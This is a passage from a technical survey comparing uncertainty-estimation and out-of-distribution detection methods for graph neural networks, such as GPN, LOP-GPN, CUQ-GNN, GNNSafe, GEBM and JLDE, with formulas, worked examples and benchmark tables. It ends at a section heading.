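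GPN also had lower accuracy and higher ECE than an ordinary GCN on seven of the eight clean graphs, all but Amazon Computers. On CoraML, its accuracy was 2 points lower and its ECE was 0.12, against 0.08 for the GCN. On the co-authorship graph Coauthor CS, its accuracy was 6 points lower and its ECE was 0.19, against 0.07.

The order reverses under heavy corruption. When Gaussian noise was added to a growing share of CoraML nodes, only GPN stayed both accurate and calibrated. Stadler and colleagues write in the main text that GPN's epistemic uncertainty decreases in this test, which appears to be a slip. Their plot shows epistemic confidence, and in the appendix they write that GPN becomes more uncertain as the corrupted share grows. The appendix's description fits the mechanism. If 80% of the nodes hold no evidence, the weighted average of the evidence falls to about a fifth, but the proportions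 between classes change little, so accuracy holds.

### Whether conflict between neighbours is reducible

Stadler and colleagues treat conflict between neighbours as aleatoric because they regard it as irreducible. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, reply that whether it is irreducible depends on how the graph grows, since more data means more nodes, some of which may be new neighbours of the node in question.

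An atom in a molecule has a fixed number of bonds however many other atoms the data contains, so a conflict between its neighbours persists, but a paper in a citation graph can keep gaining citations. Damke and Hüllermeier describe this growth with the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to link to popular ones. A node's expected number of links grows with the square root of the graph's size, so a paper with 4 links in a graph of 1,000 papers would have about 40 in a graph of 100,000. If most new neighbours share the paper's class, they eventually outweigh a neighbour from a different class. The earlier conflict was then due to a lack of data, so it should raise epistemic uncertainty. They consider this the more common case in node classification.

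The argument assumes that the larger graph comes from the same process as the smaller one, and Meneghini and colleagues show that many random graph models violate this assumption. Whether the conflict is reducible also depends on what data a user can collect. Labelling more papers does not add citations to an obscure one, so the conflict may be irreducible in practice for someone choosing which nodes to label.

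The two positions correspond to two ways of combining opinions. Up to a constant, GPN multiplies the neighbours' Dirichlet densities, each raised to the power of its weight. Damke and Hüllermeier instead take the weighted average of the densities, a rule called linear opinion pooling, and name the result LOP-GPN:

$$Q_i=\sum_j\Pi_{ij}\,\text{Dir}\bigl(1+\beta^{\text{ft}}_j\bigr).$$

When the neighbours conflict, multiplying produces a single peak at 50%, as if both neighbours had reported a coin toss. Averaging produces one peak near 0% and another near 100%, so the class may well be clear but the model does not know which it is. The aleatoric uncertainty of the average is the weighted average of the neighbours' own aleatoric uncertainties, and conflict leaves it unchanged. For the node in the earlier example, the entropy decomposition gives these values in nats:

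| Method | Neighbours | Probability of class A | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | agree | 88% | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GPN | conflict | 50% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| LOP-GPN | agree | 82% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| LOP-GPN | conflict | 50% | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The average is harder to train and compute. The entropy of a mixture of Dirichlet distributions has no simple formula, so Damke and Hüllermeier minimise an upper bound on the loss:

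$$\mathcal{L}_i\le\sum_j\Pi_{ij}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q_j^{\text{ft}}}\bigl[-\ln p_{t_i}\bigr]-H\bigl[Q_j^{\text{ft}}\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $Q_j^{\text{ft}}$ is the distribution of node $j$ from its features alone. Under this bound, training pushes the neighbours' own distributions, in proportion to their weights, towards the label of node $i$. LOP-GPN also needs every weight $\Pi_{ij}$ explicitly, where GPN only has to multiply by the matrix. On the four larger of their six graphs, Damke and Hüllermeier therefore moved very small weights back to the node itself.

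To compare the methods, they discarded the most uncertain nodes and measured accuracy on the rest. LOP-GPN matched or beat GPN at almost every rejection rate on the six graphs. The exception was the entropy-based epistemic score on CiteSeer and the two Amazon graphs, where accuracy fell among the nodes that this score ranked as most certain. This may be because the score can rank a node with no evidence from itself or its neighbours as more certain than a node with conflicting neighbours. In the example, their epistemic parts are 0.19 and 0.37 nats respectively. This would also explain why the score detected left-out classes on CoraML with an AUROC of only 45%, since left-out nodes mostly pool distributions with little evidence.

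GPN detected left-out classes better than LOP-GPN on all six graphs when nodes were scored by total evidence, but part of this lead comes from the link weights. Stadler and colleagues used the GCN's weights in GPN, whereas LOP-GPN needs weights that sum to one. When GPN also used weights that sum to one, its AUROC fell by 2.5 to 8.8 points across the six graphs, and LOP-GPN was ahead on four of them.

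One large advantage reported for LOP-GPN over GPN is doubtful. With Gaussian noise on some of the nodes in CoraML, Damke and Hüllermeier report an accuracy of 82% for LOP-GPN and 18% for GPN, although Stadler and colleagues found GPN highly robust to this noise. The two versions of GPN, which use different link weights, have the same accuracy to two decimals on each of the six graphs. A model that gives every node the same class would produce this pattern, so the gap is more likely due to a failure in these runs than to the pooling rule.

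### Message passing before the densities

A single graph may contain both reducible and irreducible conflicts, and it is hard to tell in advance which kind dominates. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *CUQ-GNN*, therefore gave up fixed pooling rules and let the network learn how to combine neighbours. Their model moves message passing to the front:

$$\text{CUQ-GNN}(X,A)=\text{PostNet}\bigl(\text{GNN}(h(X),A)\,W\bigr).$$

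Here $h$ is an encoder, $W$ is a learned matrix, and PostNet is the combination of class densities and pseudo-counts that GPN also uses. The densities now describe a node together with its neighbourhood, so they are high for kinds of conflict that were common among the training nodes. A node whose neighbourhood has a rare kind of conflict receives little evidence, which raises its epistemic uncertainty.

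None of GPN's theorems apply to Damke and Hüllermeier's model, which also has no separate score for a node's own features. They accept these limitations because they consider GPN's axioms often wrong in practice. They tested versions with PageRank spreading, GCN layers and graph attention layers. As the most uncertain nodes were removed, accuracy on the remaining nodes approached 100% for all three versions but stayed lower for GPN.

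The results for left-out classes are weaker. The table gives the AUROC of total evidence for four Dirichlet models and of softmax entropy for APPNP.

| Graph | GPN | LOP-GPN | CUQ-GNN, PageRank | CUQ-GNN, attention | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 87.1 | 84.7 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 87.5 |
| CiteSeer | 76.8 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 85.8 |
| Amazon Photos | 87.5 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| Amazon Computers | 81.0 | 78.0 | 61.7 | 75.6 | 79.3 |
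| PubMed | 72.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 59.1 | 69.4 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.9 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 64.5 |

GPN leads on three graphs, and APPNP, which does not predict evidence, leads on two. CUQ-GNN classifies the known classes more accurately on some graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, its PageRank version reached 74% accuracy, compared with 55% for GPN, although Stadler and colleagues obtained 74% for GPN in their own version of this test.

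With Gaussian noise, the PageRank version of CUQ-GNN detected the noisy nodes with an AUROC above 90% on all six graphs, but its accuracy on the clean nodes of CoraML was only 27%. Its message passing mixes the noise into clean nodes before the density estimate can reduce the noisy nodes' influence, whereas GPN computes the evidence before message passing.

### Features that the encoder discards

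Changing how a model pools evidence does not change what its loss trains the encoder to do. Hart, Lou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Improvements on Uncertainty Quantification for Node Classification via Distance-Based Regularization* that GPN's loss does not train the encoder to keep unfamiliar nodes apart from familiar ones. Their example is a citation graph whose labelled papers are about support vector machines or neural networks, and whose unlabelled papers include some on reinforcement learning. Phrases such as "actor critic" would identify the reinforcement-learning papers but do not help to separate the two labelled classes, so the encoder can discard those phrases and may place the unfamiliar papers among the familiar ones.

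A theorem about the first part of the loss, which rewards evidence for the true class, supports this. Suppose the features of different classes never overlap, and the encoder and densities can take any form. The encoder can then map each class into its own small ball, and the flow can spread that class's density evenly inside the ball and set it to zero outside. As the balls shrink, this part of the loss tends to zero. In 16 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies both the density and the pseudo-counts by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. Any unfamiliar node that the encoder maps into a ball receives all of this evidence, and the loss cannot penalise the mistake because it covers only labelled nodes.

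Hart and colleagues concede that real classes overlap and that real networks are not arbitrarily flexible, but they reason that a loss that fails to separate unfamiliar nodes in the easy case is likely to do worse in harder ones. The theorem shows that a bad solution exists, not that training finds it, and GPN's AUROC of 86% on CoraML's left-out classes shows that training does not always find it. The entropy term also stops the evidence from growing without limit, but it does not influence where the network places unfamiliar nodes, so the main objection remains.

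Their remedy is a penalty based on distances between nodes, which encourages clustered OOD nodes to stay clustered after encoding. The penalty can act on OOD nodes only if they are in the training graph, as they are in the transductive setting. Hart and colleagues report better OOD and misclassification detection than five earlier methods on eight graphs.

Meneghini and colleagues later ran all these methods on PubMed. They tested two versions of the distance penalty, one for the evidence and one for the latent representations. The table gives the AUROC of the entropy-based epistemic score.

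| Method | Left-out classes | Bernoulli noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-kernel network | 50 | 29 | 100 |
| GPN | 77 | 64 | 64 |
| GPN, distance penalty on evidence | 86 | 62 | 62 |
| GPN, distance penalty on representations | 76 | 64 | 66 |
| LOP-GPN | 65 | 69 | 77 |
| CUQ-GNN, PageRank | 64 | 62 | 99 |
| CUQ-GNN, attention | 62 | 54 | 68 |

The distance penalty on evidence improved GPN's detection of the left-out class by 9 points, the largest gain from any change to GPN in that test, but it did not help with noise. The penalty on representations, which more directly addresses the argument about discarded features, made almost no difference. Hart and colleagues' diagnosis may still be right, but the gain on this graph does not come from a better arrangement of the latent space.

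The graph-kernel network had a perfect score on Gaussian noise, but it scored 1% on CoraML in tests by Stadler and colleagues. The two studies used different graphs and uncertainty measures. Stadler and colleagues ranked nodes by total evidence, which was higher for noisy nodes. The entropy-based measure can also reflect disagreement between the network's dropout passes, which may be large where the features are extreme.

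## Energy and density scores computed from a trained network

Energy and density scores work on an ordinary GNN classifier that has already been trained and leave its predictions unchanged, whereas Dirichlet methods need their own training loss. An energy score uses the classifier's outputs, while a density score measures how close a node's internal representation is to those of the training nodes.

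### Why low energy should mean a familiar node

The scores $z_1,\dots,z_C$ that a classifier feeds into the softmax are its logits. The energy of a node is

$$E=-\ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{z_c}.$$

If one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is close to minus that logit, so large logits give low energy. Higher energy means higher epistemic uncertainty. The energy is −2.2 for the logits (1.5, 1.5) and −0.7 for (0, 0), although the softmax gives both the same probabilities.

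The energy score takes its name from energy-based models, which give an input $x$ a density proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. Under this interpretation, low-energy inputs are common in the data. However, the usual classification loss depends only on how well the network predicts labels and has no term for how common an input is.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary training still lowers the energy of familiar nodes overall. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on the logits of a labelled node with true class $t$ changes its energy by about

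$$\eta\Bigl(\sum_c p_c^2-p_t\Bigr).$$

The sum of the squared class probabilities never exceeds the largest probability, so the energy does not rise if the model already predicts the right class. With probabilities (0.7, 0.3), the energy falls by $0.12\eta$ if the first class is correct and rises by $0.28\eta$ if the second is.

This argument applies only to nodes similar to the labelled ones. All nodes share the same weights, so training updates can also lower the energy of unfamiliar nodes. The loss also does not determine the absolute level of the energy. The logits (4, 0) and (2, −2) give the same probabilities and the same loss, but their energies are −4.0 and −2.0.

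The energy score fails most clearly far from the training data. Logits of (4, 0) give an energy of about −4. If the input's features are multiplied by ten, a typical network's logits grow by roughly the same factor, to (40, 0), and the energy falls to about −40. Lower energy is meant to indicate familiar inputs, so the score wrongly treats the scaled input as far more familiar than the original.

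Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that if a network's last layer is linear, $e^{-E}$ cannot be normalized into a probability density over representations. The weighted sum in any given logit is zero or more on at least half of the representation space, so $e^{-E}$ stays above a fixed positive number there. That region has infinite volume, so the integral of $e^{-E}$ is infinite.

### Spreading energy along the links

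Wu and colleagues' method, GNNSafe, computes each node's energy from a trained GCN and then averages it with the energies of the node's neighbours:

$$E_i^{(k)}=\alpha E_i^{(k-1)}+(1-\alpha)\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}E_j^{(k-1)}.$$

Wu and colleagues repeat this averaging step twice with $\alpha=0.5$. Suppose a node from an unknown field has an energy of −3 and its neighbours average −1, while a familiar node has an energy of −2.5 and its neighbours average −5. The unfamiliar node starts with the lower energy, so it looks more familiar. After one step the energies are −2 and −3.75, and the familiar node correctly has the lower one. Averaging therefore helps if linked nodes tend to be equally familiar. Too much averaging makes all nodes' energies alike, and in their tests detection first improved and then declined as the number of steps rose from 1 to 64.

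*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one node with an extreme energy can shift the scores of all its neighbours in this step. Energies can be extreme because they are unbounded and the loss does not fix their level. The paper's method, NODESafe, adds two training penalties that reduce the variation between nodes in the length of the logit vector and in the sum of the logits. GNNSafe works on any trained network, whereas NODESafe changes the training.

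Yang and colleagues state that if every logit vector has length $M$, then $-E$ lies between $\ln C-M/\sqrt C$ and $\ln C+M/\sqrt C$. The upper limit is too low: the logits (4, 0) have length 4 and give $-E=4.02$, above the stated limit of 3.52. A valid upper limit is $\ln C+M$, so fixing the length still bounds the energy.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting OOD nodes with a GCN. The OOD nodes form a randomly generated graph in the rewired test and have randomly interpolated features in the blended test. Twitch is a set of separate user networks, one of which is used for training.

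| Test | Plain energy | GNNSafe | NODESafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, rewired graph | 71.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |
| Cora, blended features | 86.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.4 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| Twitch, other user networks | 51.2 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| Arxiv, papers after 2017 | 64.2 | 71.1 | 72.4 |

Propagating energy scores along edges improves every result, but the largest gains are on tests that favour averaging over neighbours. In the rewired and Twitch tests, every neighbour of an OOD node is also OOD. On Arxiv, new papers cite old ones, so OOD nodes can have in-distribution neighbours. There, propagation adds 7 points and NODESafe adds only 1 more.

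A detector with an AUROC of 71% can still perform poorly at a practical threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID papers, GNNSafe also accepts 87% of the papers from after 2017, and NODESafe accepts 84%.

In NODESafe, equalising the lengths improves detection by itself, and the penalty on sums helps only in combination with it. Averaged over the three Cora tests, GNNSafe has an AUROC of 91.3%. Adding only the penalty on lengths raises it to 92.6%, adding only the penalty on sums lowers it to 69.3%, and adding both raises it to 94.4%.

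Wu and colleagues also tested training with examples of OOD nodes. An extra loss pushes the energy of ID nodes below one threshold and the energy of the OOD examples above another. Using examples from one of the other Twitch networks raised GNNSafe's AUROC on Twitch from 66.8% to 95.4%. On Arxiv, using papers from 2015 and 2016 as examples raised it only from 71.1% to 74.8%. Few users have examples of the shift before it occurs.

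### Combining energy with a density

*Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lafon, Ramzi and colleagues, 2023) combines two common scores for image classifiers to correct the energy's behaviour far from the data. The method is based on the observation that energy computed from logits is better at detecting images from classes close to the known ones, while a Gaussian density fitted to the network's internal representation of each class is better at detecting very different images, because it falls with distance from the training data.

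Their method, HEAT, trains a small network to correct each score. Training lowers the corrected energy at the representations of real images and raises it at representations that the corrected model itself generates. A penalty keeps the correction small, so that it refines the original score rather than replacing it. HEAT then combines the $K$ corrected energies:

$$E_{\text{HEAT}}=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\beta E_k}.$$

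When the scores disagree, the sign of $\beta$ determines whether the lower or higher energy dominates. For two energies of −10 and −2, $\beta=-1$ gives −10.0, so one low energy is enough to make an input look familiar. With $\beta=1$, the result is −2.0, so one high energy is enough to flag the input as unfamiliar. Lafon and colleagues recommend $\beta=-1$.

HEAT does not use the graph's links in its correction or combination. When Fuchsgruber and colleagues applied it to a GCN on CoraML, it detected nodes with Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 76%, against 26% for plain energy. On the six other shifts, its AUROC ranged from 4 points below that of plain energy to 6 points above.

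### Three energies at different scales

Fuchsgruber and colleagues' own method, GEBM, combines energies that respond to a strange node, to conflict among its neighbours, and to a strange cluster. It needs no further training. GEBM first runs the trained GNN with all links removed, so that the logits $z_{jc}$ of node $j$ depend only on that node's features. It then brings the links back with smoothing weights $P_{ij}$, which come from ten averaging steps like those of GNNSafe:

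$$E_i^{\text{ind}}=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_{ic}},\qquad E_i^{\text{loc}}=-\ln\sum_c e^{\sum_j P_{ij}z_{jc}},\qquad E_i^{\text{grp}}=\sum_j P_{ij}E_j^{\text{ind}}.$$

The independent energy does not use the links. The local energy is computed from each class's logits averaged over nearby nodes. The group energy is the average of the independent energies of nearby nodes.

The order matters when neighbours disagree. Take a node that gives weight 0.5 to each of two neighbours and none to itself.

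| Logits of the two neighbours | Group energy | Local energy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (4, 0) | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 4) | −4.0 | −2.7 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 0) | −2.4 | −2.1 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 0) | −0.7 | −0.7 |

When the neighbours favour different classes, the averaged logits are (2, 2) and the local energy rises to −2.7, while the group energy stays at −4.0. Both energies are high when the neighbours have no evidence for any class, as in a cluster from an unknown field. With weights that sum to one, the local energy is never below the group energy, because the function $\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$ is convex. Conflict between neighbours therefore raises epistemic uncertainty in GEBM, whereas such conflict counts as aleatoric uncertainty under GPN's axioms.

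The combined energy is

$$E_i^{\text{GEBM}}=\ln\bigl(e^{E_i^{\text{ind}}}+e^{E_i^{\text{loc}}}+e^{E_i^{\text{grp}}}\bigr),$$

which is HEAT's rule with $\beta=1$, so a high energy at any one scale is enough. If the node in the example has an independent energy of −4.0, the conflict raises the combined energy from −2.9 to −2.3. In their experiments, however, Fuchsgruber and colleagues simply added the three energies because this worked better. The total then rises from −12.1 to −10.7, but a low energy at one scale can offset a high energy at another.

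### What the Gaussian regulariser guarantees

Removing the links does not stop the logits from growing far from the data. Before computing the three energies, GEBM therefore adds a term based on the density of each class. It fits a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ to the last internal representations $h$ of the training nodes in class $c$, and replaces the logit $z_c$ with

$$z_c+\gamma\ln\mathcal N(h\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

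The logit grows at most linearly with distance from the training data, while the logarithm of the Gaussian density falls quadratically. Far enough away, the Gaussian term dominates and the energy rises.

Suppose the representation is a single number $h$, the logit of a class is $4h$, the training nodes of the class have mean 1 and variance 1, and $\gamma=1$. For this class alone, the plain energy is −4 at $h=1$, −40 at $h=10$ and −80 at $h=20$. With the regulariser, the energy becomes −3.1, 1.4 and 101.4, so points far from the training mean now have higher energy and are scored as unfamiliar.

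Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that $e^{-E}$ then has a finite integral, so it defines a density, and that this density tends to zero as $\|h\|\to\infty$. The product of $e^{z_c}$ and a power of a Gaussian density is proportional to a Gaussian density centred at $\mu_c+\Sigma_cw_c/\gamma$, where $w_c$ holds the last layer's weights for class $c$. The result for the combined energy holds for one node at a time, with the representations of the other nodes fixed.

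Even with the guarantee, the energy can be lowest away from the training data. In the example, its minimum is −11.1 at $h=5$, four standard deviations from the training mean. A larger $\gamma$ moves the minimum closer to the mean but gives the logits less influence. Fuchsgruber and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the logits and the Gaussian term had similar ranges on the training nodes.

A second limit is that the density covers internal representations instead of inputs. In the abstract of the 2024 conference version, Fuchsgruber and colleagues claimed a density "in the data space", but their current text claims one only in the model's latent space. The difference matters because a network can map a strange input close to the training nodes. If its first layer ignores some word, even an extreme value for that word leaves the energy unchanged. Hart and colleagues raised the same problem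 about GPN's encoder.

The regularised energies can also be used as evidence for predictions. Fuchsgruber and colleagues treat $e^{-E}$ for each class as pseudo-counts, spread them over the links and add them to a prior, much as GPN does. As they replaced the features of more and more nodes with Gaussian noise, their method stayed about as accurate as GPN without needing GPN's special training. A user can instead keep the original predictions, in which case GEBM changes neither accuracy nor calibration.

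### How GEBM performed under seven shifts

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested GEBM in the inductive setting on eight versions of citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs, all homophilic. They used five data splits and five weight initializations. The table gives the AUROC on CoraML with a GCN backbone. Entropy is computed from the softmax probabilities.

| Shift | Entropy | Plain energy | GNNSafe | GEBM |
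|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out classes, last in the numbering | 89.7 | 89.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Left-out classes, most links to other classes | 87.6 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Noise with each word's own frequency | 67.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 77.7 |
| Coin-toss noise | 59.9 | 58.6 | 53.4 | 94.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 31.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 | 86.4 |
| Low homophily | 71.3 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 76.7 |
| Low PageRank | 73.0 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 57.7 |

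Plain energy is within 1.3 points of entropy on six of the seven shifts and 6 points worse on Gaussian noise, so it adds little without a correction. GNNSafe helps detect left-out classes, whose nodes form clusters. In the noise tests, it moves the AUROC towards 50%, whether it starts above or below, because averaging gives linked noisy and clean nodes similar scores.

GEBM's largest gains are on noise, but their size depends on how unusual the noise is for the dataset. On Amazon Photos, where coin-toss noise changes a product's features less, GEBM detected it with an AUROC of only 64%.

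GEBM had the best average rank on every dataset, between 2.5 and 3.8 among 11 epistemic scores. Its AUROC averaged 6 to 11 points higher than plain energy's, depending on the dataset.

GEBM is weakest on the low-PageRank shift, where plain energy benefits from the GCN's bias towards nodes with many links. GEBM computes the logits without using the links and then smooths them, which removes most of this bias. Fuchsgruber and colleagues suggest adding a fourth energy for users who need to detect unpopular nodes.

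An ablation shows what each part of GEBM contributes. The last column is the average rank over all the shifts among the six versions.

| Version | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise | Low homophily | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEBM | 89.7 | 89.8 | 73.1 | 2.6 |
| Plain energy | 87.5 | 24.7 | 67.9 | 4.1 |
| Independent energy only | 79.2 | 99.7 | 63.9 | 3.7 |
| Local energy only | 86.9 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 4.3 |
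| Group energy only | 91.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 |
| GEBM without regulariser | 90.1 | 1.4 | 71.1 | 3.1 |

Each single energy is best on the kind of shift it was designed for, and the combination is best on none of the three. A user who knows which shift to expect could therefore do better with the energy designed for it. The combination suits users who do not know, because it does not fail severely on any of the three shifts.

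Without the regulariser, almost every node with Gaussian noise scores as more familiar than the clean nodes. The result is worse than with plain energy, probably because the link-free logits contain the full noise, while message passing in the GCN mixes it with clean neighbours. Removing the regulariser barely affects the other two tests, so it mainly protects against extreme inputs.

The results also depend on the backbone. The table compares plain energy with GEBM on CoraML for three other GNNs: the graph attention network, GraphSAGE, and GIN, which sums neighbours' representations instead of averaging them.

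| Backbone | Left-out classes | Noise with word frequencies | Gaussian noise | Low homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention | 90.2 → 85.0 | 55.6 → 69.3 | 44.1 → 76.5 | 72.1 → 72.6 |
| GIN | 76.5 → 80.7 | 52.3 → 51.4 | 42.8 → 53.6 | 53.2 → 65.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 74.0 → 77.3 | 52.7 → 51.6 | 42.2 → 54.7 | 53.2 → 62.7 |

GEBM improves nine of the twelve results, but with GIN and GraphSAGE it detects Gaussian noise only slightly better than guessing. The proof applies to these networks too, so a density that vanishes at infinity does not guarantee good detection at the distances that real shifts produce.

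### Why smoothing fails on heterophilic graphs

GNNSafe, GEBM and GPN all average over linked nodes, which assumes that those nodes are similar. If most links join different classes, conflict among neighbours is normal, and GEBM's local energy is high even for familiar nodes. A node from an unknown class may also have mostly familiar neighbours, and averaging in their low energies makes it look familiar too. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a score that does not average over links.

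Their analysis uses mutual information $I(Y;Z)$, the average amount that knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. In a network for independent inputs, each layer sees only the previous layer's output, so information about the class can only shrink with depth. In a GNN, each further layer also receives data from nodes one link further away. If $Z_i$ is a node's representation after layer $i$, then

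$$I(Y;Z_{i+1})=I(Y;Z_i)-\Delta_{\text{loss}}+\Delta_{\text{gain}}.$$

The loss term can be negative, because neighbours may return information that the node's own representation had lost. The gain term comes from the newly reached nodes $G_{i+1}$ and has the upper limit

$$\Delta_{\text{gain}}\le I(Y;G_{i+1})-h_{i+1},$$

where $h_{i+1}$ is the information about the class that the new nodes share with the nearer ones. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and a node's own features and its neighbour's features both reveal the node's class. The neighbour then repeats one bit of information, and the gain is zero. If there are four classes, and the node's features narrow them to two while the neighbour's features decide between those two, the neighbour can add a full bit.

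On heterophilic graphs, different layers therefore tend to hold different information, and a score computed from only the last layer can miss some of it. This is a reason to use all layers, but it does not prove that doing so improves detection, because the theorem concerns information about the class, while a detector has to identify unusual inputs. The quantity $h$ also generally cannot be computed on real graphs.

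The resulting method, joint latent density estimation (JLDE), joins a node's representations from all layers into one vector $Z_v$, after compressing each layer while keeping at least 95% of its variance. The uncertainty is the squared mean distance to the five nearest training nodes:

$$u(v)=\Bigl(\frac15\sum_{t\in N_5(v)}\|Z_v-Z_t\|\Bigr)^2.$$

Joining the layers can reveal unusual combinations of values that separate scores miss. Suppose each of two layers gives one number per node, and the training nodes have the values (0, 0) and (10, 10). A new node with (0, 10) matches a training node exactly in each layer, so its distance to the nearest training node is zero in each layer separately but 10 in the joint space.

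Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested JLDE in the transductive setting on four heterophilic and two homophilic graphs, with ten data splits and ten weight initializations. Roman Empire is a graph of the words in an encyclopaedia article, and only 5% of its links join nodes of the same class. In Amazon Ratings, a co-purchase graph, 38% do. The table gives the AUROC of epistemic scores on a GCN with residual connections. Near noise imitates the statistics or format of the real features, and far noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

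| Graph and shift | Ensemble | Plain energy | GNNSafe | GEBM | JLDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, left-out classes | 76.2 | 72.5 | 64.8 | 53.6 | 76.9 |
| Roman Empire, near noise | 78.2 | 81.3 | 73.4 | 66.4 | 93.8 |
| Roman Empire, far noise | 86.9 | 92.0 | 81.0 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| Amazon Ratings, left-out classes | 57.9 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon Ratings, near noise | 63.6 | 56.1 | 55.3 | 47.1 | 65.4 |
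| Amazon Ratings, far noise | 50.4 | 94.4 | 67.2 | 58.9 | 99.2 |
| CoraML, left-out classes | 81.4 | 76.0 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| CoraML, near noise | 52.8 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| CoraML, far noise | 78.4 | 93.5 | 72.0 | 80.5 | 95.7 |

GNNSafe and plain energy use the same logits, so any difference between their results comes from smoothing. For left-out classes, smoothing raises the score by 5 points on the homophilic CoraML and lowers it by 8 points on the heterophilic Roman Empire. JLDE leads in all six heterophilic tests, but it beats the ensemble by less than 1 point on Roman Empire's left-out classes, and its 61% on Amazon Ratings is still weak detection.

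How reliable plain energy is depends on the architecture. It failed badly on the GCN in the GEBM tests but detects far noise well here, probably because this backbone rescales each node's representation to a standard size just before the last layer, so extreme features cannot make the logits arbitrarily large. Plain energy from three networks designed for heterophilic graphs scored between 1% and 5% on the same CoraML test.

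Smoothing did not fail on every heterophilic graph. On Chameleon, where 24% of links join nodes of the same class, GEBM had a better average rank than JLDE with two of the four backbones, but on Amazon Ratings, JLDE ranked first with all four.

A test of single layers on the left-out classes supports using all layers together. On Roman Empire and Amazon Ratings, the joint vector detected OOD nodes better than any single layer or the sum of separate scores. On CoraML, the last layer alone did as well as the joint vector.

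JLDE compares each node with the training nodes, so its running time grows with the size of the training set. It took 1.5 seconds on Roman Empire, where an ensemble of ten took 1.2, and 5.3 seconds on Amazon Ratings, where the ensemble took 48. For very large training sets, Fuchsgruber and colleagues suggest replacing the nearest-neighbour search with a density estimate that needs less computation.

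## Why published comparisons rank the methods differently

GPN detects shifted nodes best in the study that introduced it. In the study that introduced GEBM, GPN does little better than guessing under feature noise, and in the structural benchmark of Bazhenov and colleagues it ranks behind the entropy of an ordinary GCN. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different scores, training settings and shifts.

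### The same methods in three studies

Three studies ran several of the same methods on CoraML. Stadler and colleagues kept the out-of-distribution nodes in the training graph and perturbed one node at a time. Fuchsgruber and colleagues, in the GEBM study, removed the out-of-distribution nodes before training and perturbed half of all nodes at once. Meneghini and colleagues reused Stadler and colleagues' setup in 2026.

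Each cell of the table lists the AUROCs from these three studies in order of year. A dash means the study did not report the score. The class-probability score is the highest probability in the 2021 study and the entropy in the other two.

| Score | Left-out classes | Coin-toss noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN, with neighbours | 86 / 88 / 84 | 55 / 52 / 58 | 57 / 56 / 58 |
| GPN, features only | 81 / – / – | 89 / – / – | 100 / – / – |
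| Ensemble of GCNs, disagreement | 74 / 74 / 81 | 57 / 64 / 61 | 65 / 53 / 54 |
| Ensemble of GCNs, class probabilities | 82 / 90 / 85 | 64 / 59 / 67 | 34 / 30 / 8 |
| Single GCN, class probabilities | 82 / 90 / – | 64 / 60 / – | 9 / 32 / – |
| Single GCN, energy | 83 / 90 / – | 66 / 59 / – | 0 / 26 / – |

The studies' results for GPN's score with neighbours differ by less than 6 points in every test. The large gap under coin-toss noise, 89% in one study and 52% in another, arises because the 89% is for the features-only score. Fuchsgruber and colleagues reported the 52% because they wanted a single epistemic measure for each method and chose the one with neighbours.

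That choice is reasonable for a user who cannot predict the shift, since the features-only score is worse on left-out classes. But it puts GPN at a disadvantage in the noise tests, where GEBM benefits from an energy that ignores the links. On Amazon Photos, GPN's features-only score detected coin-toss noise with an AUROC of 75% in the GPN study, while GEBM reached 64% in the later study.

An ensemble's rank depends just as much on the uncertainty score used. In the GEBM study, disagreement among the members detects left-out classes with an AUROC of 74%, while the entropy of their predictions reaches 90%, level with energy. Under Gaussian noise, disagreement does better than entropy, at 53% against 30%.

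Two studies can also use different formulas for "epistemic uncertainty". Damke and Hüllermeier scored LOP-GPN by its total evidence and obtained an AUROC of 85% for the left-out classes of CoraML. Meneghini and colleagues used the entropy decomposition and obtained 51%. On the co-authorship graph Coauthor CS, the entropy-based epistemic score had an AUROC of 15%, while the same model's aleatoric score had 88%.

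### Training setting, backbone and tuning

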